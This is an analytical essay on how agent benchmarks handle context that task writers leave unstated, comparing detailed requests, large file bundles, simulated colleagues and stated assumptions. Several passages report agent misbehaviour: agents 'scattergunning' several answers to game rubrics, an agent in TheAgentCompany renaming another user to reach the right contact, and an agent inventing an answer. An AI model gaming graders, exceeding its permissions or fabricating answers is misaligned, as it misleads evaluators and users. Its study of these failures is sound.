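All three experiments remove information that someone had written down. Patwardhan and colleagues started from requests experts had written, Pu and colleagues from existing benchmark tasks, and Huang and colleagues from full versions they had specified themselves. Each experiment used the full request as the standard for comparison. None of these methods can measure the effect of context that the task writer never recorded, because there is nothing to delete.

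In the watchlist task, LHAW's model could delete the limit of 3.5 or the instruction to write one page, but it could not delete the cash convention, which would have changed the answer, because the request never mentioned it. Most agents might report 3.75 and fail even with the full request, in which case Pu and colleagues would probably exclude the task as too hard before deleting anything. Selecting tasks that agents can already do makes the effect of a deletion easier to see, but it also tends to exclude tasks that agents already fail because of unstated context.

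The measured losses also can't be used to estimate the effect of unrecorded context, because removal experiments don't show whether the details that authors leave out matter as much as the details removed. Unrecorded details could matter less on average, because many really are obvious, or more, because nobody else at the firm thought to check them.

### An experiment with colleagues and outsiders

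A better experiment would vary what the person attempting the task already knows. Suppose two banks each turn 20 pieces of past credit work into tasks. Analysts from both banks attempt all 40 tasks, except any based on work they took part in, using only the requests and attached files. Graders who don't know where each analyst works then score the results as they would an agent's.

If *p* is a pass rate, with the analysts' bank as the first letter and the tasks' bank as the second, the advantage of working on one's own firm's tasks is

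$$\text{own-firm advantage}=\frac{(p_{AA}-p_{BA})+(p_{BB}-p_{AB})}{2}$$

For example, analysts from bank A might pass 80% of their own bank's tasks and 50% of bank B's, while analysts from B pass 70% of their own and 40% of A's. Each bank's analysts do better on their own tasks than the other bank's analysts do, by 40 percentage points on A's tasks and 20 on B's, so the average advantage is 30 points. If bank A has better analysts, that raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. The average therefore mostly reflects the effect of knowing a firm's habits when the request and files don't explain them.

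Pass rates alone could still miss important differences. In the watchlist task, an outsider who reports 3.75 would fail, and so would a colleague who reports 3.56 because they had never seen the email about the deposits. The difference between 3.75 and 3.56 comes from the firm's convention, and the difference between 3.56 and the memo's 3.0 comes from the client's history, which even colleagues may not know. The experiment should therefore record the figures and choices behind each answer.

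Two banks might also share a convention that a third lacks, so the experiment would need several firms to give a general estimate. It can't detect professional knowledge that all the analysts share but an agent lacks, though having agents attempt the same tasks could help find it. An agent that does about as well as the outsiders but worse than the colleagues is probably missing firm-specific context, while one that does worse than the outsiders has some other weakness.

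The researchers could then ask the colleagues what they relied on, add that information to the request and have the agents try again. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they gave their coding agent notes on unwritten project rules. Adding information, unlike deleting it, can measure the value of context that was never in the request, if someone can put that context into words.

The main obstacle is the expert time required. With three analysts from each bank on every task, the two-bank version needs 240 attempts. Experts need an average of 404 minutes for a public GDPval task, so at that rate the attempts would take about 1,600 hours. Grading each attempt for 109 minutes would add about 440 more. Asking only for the main figures and the recommendation would take much less time, and in the watchlist task it would be enough to expose both the convention and the email.

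## Large reference bundles and how agents perform with them

Several benchmarks from 2026 use requests that were short from the start, rather than deleting details as removal experiments do, and leave the agent to find the details in a large reference bundle. Even the best agents fail most tasks on some of these benchmarks, and the size of the bundle is only one possible reason.

### How task writers fill a bundle

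A bundle has to contain the files used to produce the gold deliverable and enough other material that the agent has to search for them. For the watchlist memo, the analyst could attach the borrower's accounts, the earlier memos and the email about the deposits. The analyst could then add irrelevant files, such as the borrower's insurance certificates, and stale ones, such as its accounts from three years ago. A note from a colleague who assumed the deposits were restricted could also be added, but it would conflict with the email, so the bundle would need something like a policy or a later confirmation to show which one to follow.

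*DAYJOB*, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), includes files of all these kinds. Its examples include a nursing-home patient's chart that contains maintenance and fire-drill records, and a 2026 expansion proposal that comes with a site evaluation from 2019. In another task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a later chat message from the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. The message is a screenshot, so an agent that only searches text will miss it.

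*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gets its files from role play. Mercor put bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had them deliver a project over 5 to 10 days to another expert, who played the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks they produced became the bundle, which holds 166 files on average, and experts then wrote tasks that depend on those files. Some of the clutter, and perhaps some of the conventions, should therefore come from the work itself, much as they do in a real firm.

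*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies more on automation. Agents designed folder structures for five jobs, from logistics manager to researcher, with redundant folders and ambiguous names. A crawler filled the folders with public papers, code and reports, and language models wrote emails and meeting notes that refer to them. Some documents exist in several versions. The five workspaces contain 20,476 files, over half of them in the researcher's, and an average task needs about five files. Automation makes it easy to add files, but such a workspace will contain a convention only if someone thinks to include it.

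### Checking that the files are enough

A large bundle can still lack an email that the task depends on. Every DAYJOB task went through three layers of review for correctness, completeness and solvability, but Finley and colleagues do not say whether any reviewer attempted a task without seeing the expected answer.

Vidgen and colleagues did run such a trial. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks completed 96 of the 480 from scratch. This exposed a minor problem with the request, the rubric or other task details in 10% of those 96, and the team then applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset. The paper gives no pass rate for these experts, so it isn't clear how often their answers matched the gold deliverable.

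The trial didn't catch everything. Task writers could also test their drafts on leading agents and make them harder, which favours difficult tasks but also tasks that agents fail because something is missing. By July 2026 agents were getting higher scores by offering several answers where the rubric called for one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning" and concede that it was arguably correct where the task had left something open. An agent might build a valuation on both the mean and the median, for example, because nothing specified which to use.

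For the revised version, released in September, the team added the missing details to emails, spreadsheets and other documents, so the context was available but still unstated. Experts audited the tasks three times, twice to check that each had a single correct answer and once to check that the clues were placed fairly. The team kept 240 tasks. A new judge gives no credit for a criterion if the agent hedges its answer.

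For each task in Workspace-Bench, annotators drew a dependency graph showing the smallest set of files an agent must use and how those files relate. Tang and colleagues also gave 100 of the tasks to 20 experts, who had only the instructions and the files but could use AI agents as assistants. The experts met 80.7% of the rubric criteria, so most of what the rubrics require can be worked out from the instructions and files. They may have missed the rest through their own mistakes or because the files don't support those criteria.

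### Short requests and many files in DAYJOB

DAYJOB has 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks, including watchlist memos in finance. Its requests are much shorter than GDPval's and its reference bundles are much larger, but the rubrics are of similar length. The finance figures below, except for the hours, cover only the 50 finance tasks that Surge AI has made public.

| | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance | GDPval public set |
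|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the request (mean) | 49 | 81 | 337 |
| Files per task (mean) | 20 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Rubric criteria (median) | 47.5 | 57.5 | 47 |
| Estimated hours for a professional (mean) | 13.6 | 16.6 | 6.7 |

The hours are estimates and may be somewhat high. In the APEX-Agents trial, experts took an average of 1.37 hours on tasks estimated at 1.70.

The shortest healthcare request reads "Please draft a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M." An M&M is a morbidity and mortality meeting, where clinicians review cases that went badly. The agent has to work out from the chart what the document should contain. Every task opens with standard instructions to infer the agent's role, workplace and deliverable from the files, and not to ask for clarification. The agent can run programs and edit files but can't search the web.

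A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then opens the finished files and marks each criterion as met or not met. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Finley and colleagues tested 30 models, each at a particular reasoning setting, with five attempts per task. On the September 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra came second with 11.6% and 21.5%, and the median model passed 0.6% and 2.5%.

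### A price in cents

In one finance task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on an emerging-markets fund, and the agent must say whether any issues should stop the reports from going out. The bundle has 13 files, including the firm's rules on which price sources to use, price and exchange-rate files from four sources, three reports from the accounting system and two emails.

Someone had typed in ten share prices from screenshots of Bloomberg, a financial data service. The screenshot for the company Nerovexa shows a price of 261.200 ZAr, meaning South African cents. But a table in the email lists the currency as ZAR, meaning rand, and the person entered the price as rand. A rand is 100 cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million.

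The rubric has 20 criteria. The agent must find this error, put the overstatement at about $25.7 million and advise the firm to hold the reports until it corrects the price. It must also notice two other prices that break the firm's rules on sources, and recognise that typing prices in by hand is a weakness in the firm's controls. It must not flag another company's share price, which is correct after a stock split.

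GPT-5.6 Sol found both breaches of the source rules, which together understated the fund by $132,000, and advised holding the reports. It did not flag the Nerovexa price and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay. A firm that followed this advice would have fixed the two breaches but sent out reports that still contained the larger error in the Nerovexa price.

The task doesn't state the difference between ZAr and ZAR, which a fund accountant should know or check. The files contain everything else the task requires. The published account doesn't show whether the model looked at the screenshot and missed the lower-case letter, or never looked at it.

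### A diagnosis the chart contradicts

In a healthcare task, an urgent-care clinician wants lab results interpreted before sending a patient home with the steroid prednisone. The clinician describes the case as "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial nerve weakness that usually gets better. Seven of the nine PDFs in the bundle are administrative forms.

The chart, however, records slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture. Together these could point to a tear in a neck artery, which can cause a stroke. The chart doesn't record whether the patient could move the forehead or close the eyelid, which helps doctors tell Bell's palsy from a stroke. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis, to withhold prednisone until someone has ruled out a tear or other acute loss of blood supply, and to recommend urgent transfer to an emergency department that can treat strokes.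 The request mentions only the lab results, so the rubric requires more than the request does. This is easier to defend here than in tasks where less is at stake.

GPT-5.6 Sol approved both the prednisone and the discharge. In its reasoning, it considered that a blood vessel problem might explain the facial weakness and neck pain, but then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary". A Grok model with the same record connected the neck pain to a possible arterial injury and recommended holding the discharge. The files therefore contained enough to recover the unstated context, and GPT-5.6 Sol had found the crucial facts before it deferred to the clinician.

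### Forgiving a few missed criteria

Passing every criterion is a demanding standard when there are about 50 of them. If an agent met each of 50 criteria 97% of the time, and its misses were unrelated to each other, it would pass only about 22% of attempts:

$$0.97^{50}\approx 0.22$$

Allowing one miss would raise this imaginary agent's pass rate to about 56%, and allowing five would raise it to over 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar strict score, but its pass rate rises much less when misses are allowed.

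| Rule for passing | Opus 5.5, healthcare | Opus 5.5, finance | Median, healthcare | Median, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| At most one miss | 37.8% | 32.9% | not given | not given |
| At least 90% of criteria | 62.4% | 58.3% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

The difference suggests that the actual misses are clustered. An agent that misunderstands the main point of a task will probably fail several criteria at once, and some tasks are harder than others. Even when an attempt can miss a tenth of the criteria and pass, Opus 5.5 fails about four attempts in ten, so strict grading explains a good part of its low score but not all of it.

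The looser rules also have a flaw, because DAYJOB weights every criterion equally. In the fund-report task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error but advise releasing the reports once someone confirms that the quote is in cents, without waiting for the correction. The agent could miss only one of the 20 criteria and pass at a 95% threshold, even though the client would receive the wrong figures.

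Mistakes by the judge also add up under the strict rule. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that the agent had met, a flawless deliverable with 50 criteria would pass only about 60% of the time. Finley and colleagues do not report how often their judge disagrees with experts. Vidgen and colleagues compared the original APEX-Agents judge with human grades and found that it wrongly failed 4 of 212 criteria, or 1.9%.

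Sometimes a single criterion accounts for most of the failures. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday errands, including choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files behind its choice, which the request had asked for. These attempts received the same grade as an agent that chose a closed restaurant.

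### AA-Briefcase, APEX-Agents, Workspace-Bench and GDPx

AA-Briefcase simulates four multi-week projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the benchmark's 91 tasks draw on nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 25,000 Slack messages, and the sources often contradict each other. The main score is an Elo rating, based on wins and losses as in chess, that combines rubric results with pairwise comparisons of analysis and presentation. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a revised version as part of the company's main index.

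Scores on APEX-Agents have risen quickly. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, met every criterion in 24.0% of attempts. After the September revision Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%, and a later, undated leaderboard from Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. Newer models explain part of the rise, but Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks also raised scores.

DAYJOB's best score of 24% could reflect the number of criteria in its tasks rather than bundles that are much harder to search. APEX-Agents also requires agents to meet every criterion, but its original tasks had only four on average. An agent that met each criterion 97% of the time would pass 89% of tasks with four criteria, but only 22% of tasks with 50. Requiring every criterion lowers scores even when there are so few. On the law tasks, Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* gives GPT-6 Astra 73.4%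 when it must meet every criterion and 88.9% with partial credit.

Workspace-Bench reports the share of criteria met, which is a much more lenient measure. The best combination of model and harness, GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent, met nearly 60% of the criteria in May 2026, about 20 points below the experts who used AI assistants. The models in that comparison are now at least a generation old.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields, from chip design to law. Under30CEO reports that GDPx tasks have a default limit of eight hours, and that one finance task requires the agent to work through about 2,000 files on a private equity deal. When SemiAnalysis released the benchmark on 2 November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters, which are unrelated to missing context, also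 lowered some models' scores in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Files | What the score counts | Top score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB, healthcare and finance | 20 and 26 per task | Attempts that meet every criterion | 24.7% and 23.9% | September 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | Nearly 2,000 in four projects | Tasks with every criterion met | 3% | June 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 166 per project in the original version | Attempts that meet every criterion | 82.4% | Undated, after the September 2026 revision |
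| Workspace-Bench | 20,476 in five workspaces | Share of criteria met | About 60% | May 2026 |
| GDPx | About 2,000 in one finance task | Attempts that pass | 12% | November 2026 |

Two of the five builders sell training data. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for licence, and Surge AI promotes the gains models make after training on its datasets. Both have a commercial interest in showing that models fall short at the kind of work their data trains models to do. That doesn't make their results wrong, and both have published many of their tasks, so others can check the results.

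Artificial Analysis tests and compares models and lists no training data among its products. Workspace-Bench comes mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, which develops its own AI models. SemiAnalysis got its GDPx tasks from 14 specialist partners, and Under30CEO doesn't report whether the partners also sell training data.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

Even when the bundle contains the earlier memos and the email about the deposits, an agent can fail the watchlist task in several ways, and strict grading gives each the same fail. The agent may never have opened the email, or may have read it without realising that it affects the ratio. It may have calculated 3.0 correctly but lacked the judgement to warn the manager that last year's agreement might have lapsed. Or it may have done all of this correctly but left out a page reference.

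The clearest evidence about search comes from the revised APEX-Agents. Bennett and colleagues told every model that emails and messages might contain relevant information, then counted how often each model searched them. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched in 93.1% of runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched in only about 15%. Kimi K3's pass rate on a task was 29.7% higher when it searched, the largest gain of any model. Sometimes a model sorted out confusing messages in one run and didn't look at them in the next, so the failure to search was not always due to a lack of ability.

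These gains may overstate the value of searching, because the models chose when to search and may have been more careful in other ways on the runs where they did. Finding the messages didn't always lead to a pass. Claude models searched slightly less often than Gemini models but were generally better at using what they found to pass.

AA-Briefcase suggests that search causes only some of the failures. Artificial Analysis determined the minimum number of files a model would have to read to meet each criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. If the criteria are otherwise equally hard, having to combine many files lowers these models' pass rate by around 15 percentage points. But they also failed about 45% of the criteria that required no files.

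It is harder to tell whether an agent that opened the right file understood why it mattered. Workspace-Bench tries to measure this with a judge model, which uses the log of each run to reconstruct which files the agent used and how it connected them. Tang and colleagues then compare this reconstruction with the annotators' dependency graph. Agents were better at identifying the right files than at working out how they were related, and did particularly badly on tasks that required tracing versions of a document. Some agents did well on both files and relations but still met few criteria, so their problem was how they used the material.

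The same study's error breakdown is less useful for this purpose. Most failures involved missing content or faulty reasoning, and content can be missing because the agent never found it, ignored it or forgot to include it.

DAYJOB's case studies can distinguish the causes of failure in individual attempts. In the urgent-care case, the model's reasoning shows that it had noticed the warning signs, so the failure was one of judgement. In another case, Qwen 3.8 Max misunderstood payment records it had already used. It counted electronic payments as printed cheques, which gave it 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138 and led it to recommend the more expensive option.

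*DAYJOB: Tax* (Surge AI, 2026) is a later set of 50 tax tasks, on which the best model passed 10.8% of attempts at a 95% threshold. One task gives an even clearer example. A client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra model compared the two dates correctly but didn't mention the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. The client had already given the relevant dates, so the omission was not caused by a failure to find them in the bundle.

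But Surge AI chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Only the effect of strict grading is easy to measure across all of DAYJOB, because anyone with the verdicts can recalculate the scores under a different rule. The near-universal zero scores on GDPx's finance and law tasks are the least informative result, because poor search, poor judgement, a harsh rubric or an unsolvable task could all produce them.

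A direct test would run the same agents twice, once with the full bundle and once with only the files they need, much as Zheng and colleagues did with ENTLORE. Workspace-Bench's graphs already list the necessary files for each task, so the comparison would be easy to repeat there. A third run could also mark the passages that matter for the agents. Any remaining failures would come from judgement, execution or the rubric, and an expert could read those attempts to identify the cause.

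## Detailed prompts, large bundles and questions to a colleague: what each gains and loses

An analyst who turns the watchlist memo into a task must decide whether and where to state the cash convention. It can go in the request, in old memos among the attached files, or in the instructions for a simulated manager who explains it if the agent asks. The analyst can also leave it out and credit an agent that states its assumption clearly. The choice is a tradeoff between specification (how fully the agent learns what its grade depends on) and realism (how closely its situation resembles that of a person doing the job).

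A long request can be realistic, depending on who receives it. A freelancer on a first assignment for the bank would expect a full brief, while an analyst who has worked there for years might get one sentence. The task's author has to decide which of them the agent stands in for.

### Putting the context in the request

The case for a detailed request rests on three premises:

1. It is unfair to fail an agent over a fact it had no way of knowing.
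2. The author can write down the facts that the grade depends on.
3. Once the request contains those facts, any remaining failure is the agent's own.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance, turns this into guidance for task writers. Experts describe the work scenario, the background materials or knowledge the task requires, and the output they want in detail, and they supply a reference answer. For the watchlist memo, the scenario would be the bank's review of its borrowers, the background would include how the bank treats cash and deposits, and the output would be a one-page memo with a recommendation.

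Software can do some of the checking for missing context. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a program that generates a simulated organisation and its tasks. Before any agent starts, an automatic check confirms that every request includes what the correct outcome depends on, such as the recipients of a message or the document to update. This is presumably easier when the same program creates the correct outcomes. A real memo comes with no list of the facts behind it, and the curse of knowledge makes it hard for the author to notice which facts are missing.

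The fairness premise doesn't cover standards that the whole profession shares, so a request that reminds the agent to match figures to the accounts doesn't test whether it would do so unprompted, as the job requires.

Detailed requests make failures easier to attribute but successes harder to interpret, because the author has already decided what matters. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the job of a marketing intern who must choose advertising channels within a budget. Without help, it earned 0.31 of the available credit. When a person told it to treat the choice as a knapsack problem (finding the most valuable set of items that fits a limit), it earned 0.85. With the correct population data as well, it earned 1.00. The last score shows that the model can carry out the method, but the person who gave the hint had already chosen it.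 Similarly, once the watchlist request includes "subtract all 12 million of cash", the agent only has to subtract, divide and write a clear page.

Detailed specification also affects which work becomes a task. *Xpertbench* kept only prompts with clearly definable success criteria and dropped those that relied on subjective preference. This makes grading fairer but probably excludes work such as judging whether a letter to an unhappy client has the right tone.

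### Leaving the context in the files

The argument for a large bundle is that finding context is part of the job, so a request that supplies the context leaves out some of what an employer pays for. This assumes that the bundle resembles the files a professional would have and contains what the expert relied on.

Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, make a good case for the first claim. Their benchmark has 70 requests about complete spreadsheets, each written as its author would ask a colleague. The median request is 55.5 words long, and 58 of the 70 never use the word "tab" or "sheet". In one, the user wants the location of a power cabinet whose label appears only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet. Garre and colleagues note that people who use a file every day know which tab is out of date and which figure the finance department trusts, but that the file rarely sets out these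 rules in one place.

Someone who inherits a spreadsheet at work can often ask the previous owner about it, but the agents in this benchmark can't ask anyone. If the file doesn't settle which tab is current, the agent can only guess or report the problem. Garre and colleagues account for this in 14 of the tasks, where a good answer has to point out that a figure in the request is wrong or that the file can't answer part of it.

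It is harder to make the bundle resemble a professional's real files, because the person who assembles it usually knows the answer. They may leave out files that would have misled an analyst, or include wording that gives the answer away.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) reports this second problem, known as answer leakage, in the benchmark's own files. Its 223 tasks test whether a model recognises what kind of problem it faces before it starts work. In one, a manager wants an improvement plan for a difficult engineer. The file records that the engineer once sued a former employer and is the only person who maintains three critical systems. An expert would realise that the plan may end up as evidence in court, but the request doesn't mention this, following a principle Maloo calls "don't instruct, measure".

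When Maloo reviewed the files during development, some of them already contained the judgement that the rubric was supposed to test.

| File | What gave the answer away | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract review | A note calling some terms "Surprisingly loose" | The terms alone |
| Acquisition | The price already expressed as a multiple | The raw financial figures |
| Fraud analysis | Patterns already sorted into high and low confidence | The raw transactions |

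Maloo also looked for subtler signals. A fact on its own line, or after the word "notably", attracts attention whatever it means. Maloo rewrote such passages to match the surrounding text and kept every fact a practitioner would need.

These changes should make the tasks a better test of recognition, and even the best model met all the essential criteria on only 27.9% of them. That low score doesn't prove the leaks are gone, since strict criteria also lower scores and Maloo had no human results for comparison. Running each task with both the old and the new files would show how much the leaks had helped. A reviewer who knows the answer may also miss some leaks, for the same reason that an author misses gaps. One quick test would be to show a model the watchlist files without the request and ask which facts look important. If it picked out the email about the deposits every time, the email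 would probably stand out too much.

Cleaning can also go too far. Real files are full of colleagues' opinions, and a contract review might well describe a term as surprisingly loose. Such a comment is ordinary context if a colleague wrote it during the original work, but it is a leak if the task's author added it during packaging. The same test applies to a "net debt" row in the borrower's spreadsheet.

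One way to avoid choosing files to fit an answer is to create the workplace first. *WorkWorlds* (2026) does this, and criticises earlier simulated companies for containing only the systems and data that their tasks need, with no history of past operations. In *OfficeTown*, Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026) simulate organisations in which language models play the staff and produce documents over months. One firm started with 27 files and added 470 over 181 simulated days. Task bundles average 44.5 files and contain what the responsible employee could open when the work was assigned, without later solutions or anything meant for the grader.

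A snapshot like this avoids accidentally including the finished answer in the bundle, but the quality of its history is limited by the models that wrote it. A simulated bank will have a private convention about cash only if its simulated staff happened to adopt one. Bundles of real files also have gaps, because they lack whatever nobody wrote down, such as the manager's reason for deleting the forecast.

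Bundles also take more work to build and more money to run. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) report that 20 people spent about 3,000 hours building the benchmark *TheAgentCompany*, which consists of a simulated software firm and 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. The most successful agent they tested needed about 27 steps and cost about $4 per task. Models have become cheaper and better since then, but an agent that has to search for facts still does more work than one that has them in its prompt.

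### Letting the agent ask someone

A task can include a simulated colleague or client, played by a language model with private instructions. This lets the agent ask when it is unsure, as professionals do, and get explanations that no file contains. The answers must be stable enough for the scores to be meaningful.

Xu et al. include simulated coworkers in 41 of their tasks. In one task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form using the company's files and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous points. It earns five points for answering all 16 questions on the form correctly and three for contacting the right director. Agents did badly on tasks that involved the chat system. One agent that couldn't find the right person changed another user's name to that person's.

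A simulated client can also test whether the agent notices what is missing. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a user asks a phone agent to pay a friend back for concert tickets but gives neither the name nor the amount. The simulated user knows both but answers only what the agent asks, so an agent that asks only for the name still doesn't know how much to send.

Both examples work because the author knew what the agent would need to ask. The prompt for a marketing manager simulated by Fu et al. consists mainly of four prepared replies that tell the agent which manual or folder to open, with an instruction to add no further details. When an agent asked which advertising channels would suit a $10,000 student campaign, the manager referred it to a handbook, whereas a real marketing manager would probably have had an opinion. A simulated bank manager can likewise explain the cash convention only if the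 analyst thought to record it, so this design doesn't overcome the curse of knowledge.

Letting agents question a simulated manager can help expose missing context. If several agents in a pilot run ask whether "debt" means gross or net and the manager has no answer, the analyst learns that something is missing and could add the answer to the manager's instructions. With a fixed bundle, an agent that picks the wrong definition of debt fails without giving the analyst this warning.

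A simulator without an answer may also make one up. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, describe a simulated phone customer who claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that an agent in TheAgentCompany also made up an answer when a simulated executive unexpectedly replied with a question of her own.

Simulated people are also easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 451 people across 165 tasks. Compared with these people, the 31 simulators tended to be too cooperative and to give complete information at the start, and agents succeeded more often with the simulators. A busy bank manager is probably no more forthcoming than a retail customer.

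Simulated users can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people, depending on the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries attempt τ-bench's retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, its success rate fell to 39.0%. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their success rate over only five simulated runs each, and a second set of simulated runs wouldn't have produced exactly 0% and 60% either.

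Changing only the model that plays the user can also change the score. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured success rates from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulated users. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, Jain and Sandhu found average scores from 0.644 to 0.796 across seven simulated users on 375 tasks. They ran each task only once with each simulated user, so part of that spread is variation between runs. Still, a gap of about 0.15 could easily hide a real difference between two agents tested with different simulated users.

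Xu and colleagues are less worried. In an early version of their 41 tasks, they found one run in which a simulated colleague caused a problem, and they fixed it. They also put the cost of an exchange at no more than 2.4 cents. But they were looking for conspicuous errors, and the most common fault Jain and Sandhu found is easy to miss. Simulated users often gave information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. If the simulated bank manager opens with "we subtract cash", the agent can still earn full marks, but the task no longer tests whether it would have asked.

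The experiments described earlier show that answers can recover some of the loss from missing details, but forcing an agent to ask isn't a substitute for noticing a gap. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports that requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question brought no overall improvement on 296 tasks adapted to different users and raised the average number of steps from 28 to 38. Pu and colleagues' wording is a reasonable model, since it explained how to ask for missing details but let the agent decide whether to ask.

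### Stating the assumption

An agent can also proceed without asking if it explains what it assumed and how the result would change under another reading. For the watchlist memo, the agent would report three ratios.

| Reading | Net debt (millions) | Ratio | On the watchlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross debt | 60 | 3.75 | Yes |
| Subtract cash, but not customer deposits | 57 | 3.56 | Yes |
| Subtract all cash | 48 | 3.0 | No |

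The agent's memo could recommend listing the borrower unless the bank subtracts cash and counts the deposits as cash. The manager knows both facts and could settle the matter in seconds. Such a memo differs from the "scattergunning" of answers in APEX-Agents because it gives one recommendation and the facts that would reverse it.

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, according to guidance reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025). A trivial question may waste the user's time, and the model can often state its assumption instead and let the user correct it. The model should usually attempt the task unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, the request is too unclear, or the task is too difficult to complete with the information available.

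A professional would probably accept a stated assumption in a draft, where the reader can resolve the uncertainty quickly and nothing irreversible has happened. They would be less willing to accept one if the agent could have found the answer in the files, or if the deliverable was going straight to a client or regulator. The method also becomes impractical when many choices are open. Five independent choices with two options each give 32 combinations, which is too many to present as separate versions of a memo. The agent should then show only the choices that change the recommendation.

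A cautious draft can also disappoint the user. In a case from *PersonaCUABench*, a user who worried about costs wanted a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent drafted an $1,800 offer but did not send it. The user still wanted to hire the person and rated the result two out of five.

Researchers disagree about whether to reward agents for stating an assumption and proceeding. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent invented a constraint when it could have asked. That is reasonable when a simulated user can answer, but when nobody is available, the same sentence at least warns the reader. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) more usefully separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing a gap. A manager would want to know that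 an agent that reports 3.75 without comment belongs in the last group.

An agent can only disclose a choice that it notices. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that must record its assumptions before it derives anything. Later steps cite these assumptions, so a reader can trace what depends on each one. According to the paper, the system may still fail to recognise that it made a choice. For example, an agent that takes "debt" to mean gross debt without considering other meanings will not record that assumption.

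Noticing that context is missing isn't always enough either. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent working from engineering briefs marked some items as assumed. Under a rule that let it ask only about those items, it got three fewer outcomes right because it didn't ask about items it had marked.

### The watchlist task in four forms

All four versions below start from the original request and the borrower's accounts.

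| Form | What the analyst adds | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed request | "Subtract cash from debt first, and count the customer deposits as cash." | The agent can read accounts, follow a method and write a clear memo |
| Large bundle | Three earlier memos with their accounts, last year's email about the deposits, and unrelated or outdated files | The agent can infer a convention from old work and connect it with an email |
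| Simulated manager | A manager who knows the convention and the agreement about deposits, and explains each only when the agent asks about it | The agent notices both gaps and asks specific questions |
| Stated assumption | "Nobody is available to answer questions. State any assumption that affects your recommendation, and show the alternative." | The agent can identify the choices that matter and work out their effects |

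The simulated manager needs precise instructions about when to reveal the convention. It should do so if the agent asks "Does debt mean gross or net?" but not if the agent asks "Can you provide more details?", because the second question doesn't show that the agent has noticed anything in particular. *ClarEval* also treats such generic questions as failures. The sentence added in the stated-assumption form is itself a hint, because it suggests that something may be missing. Leaving it out would test whether the agent discloses assumptions without a reminder.

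The expected answer can be 3.0 only in the first three forms. In the stated-assumption form, the agent has no evidence of how the bank treats cash, so a good memo could recommend listing the borrower and still be useful to the manager.

Running the same agent on several forms of a task helps locate its weakness. If it fails with the detailed request, the problem is in its reading, calculation or writing. If it passes with the detailed request but fails with the bundle, it probably had trouble finding or interpreting the context. If it fails with the simulated manager but writes a good memo when told to disclose assumptions, it can find the gaps when told to look for them.

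### Choosing a form

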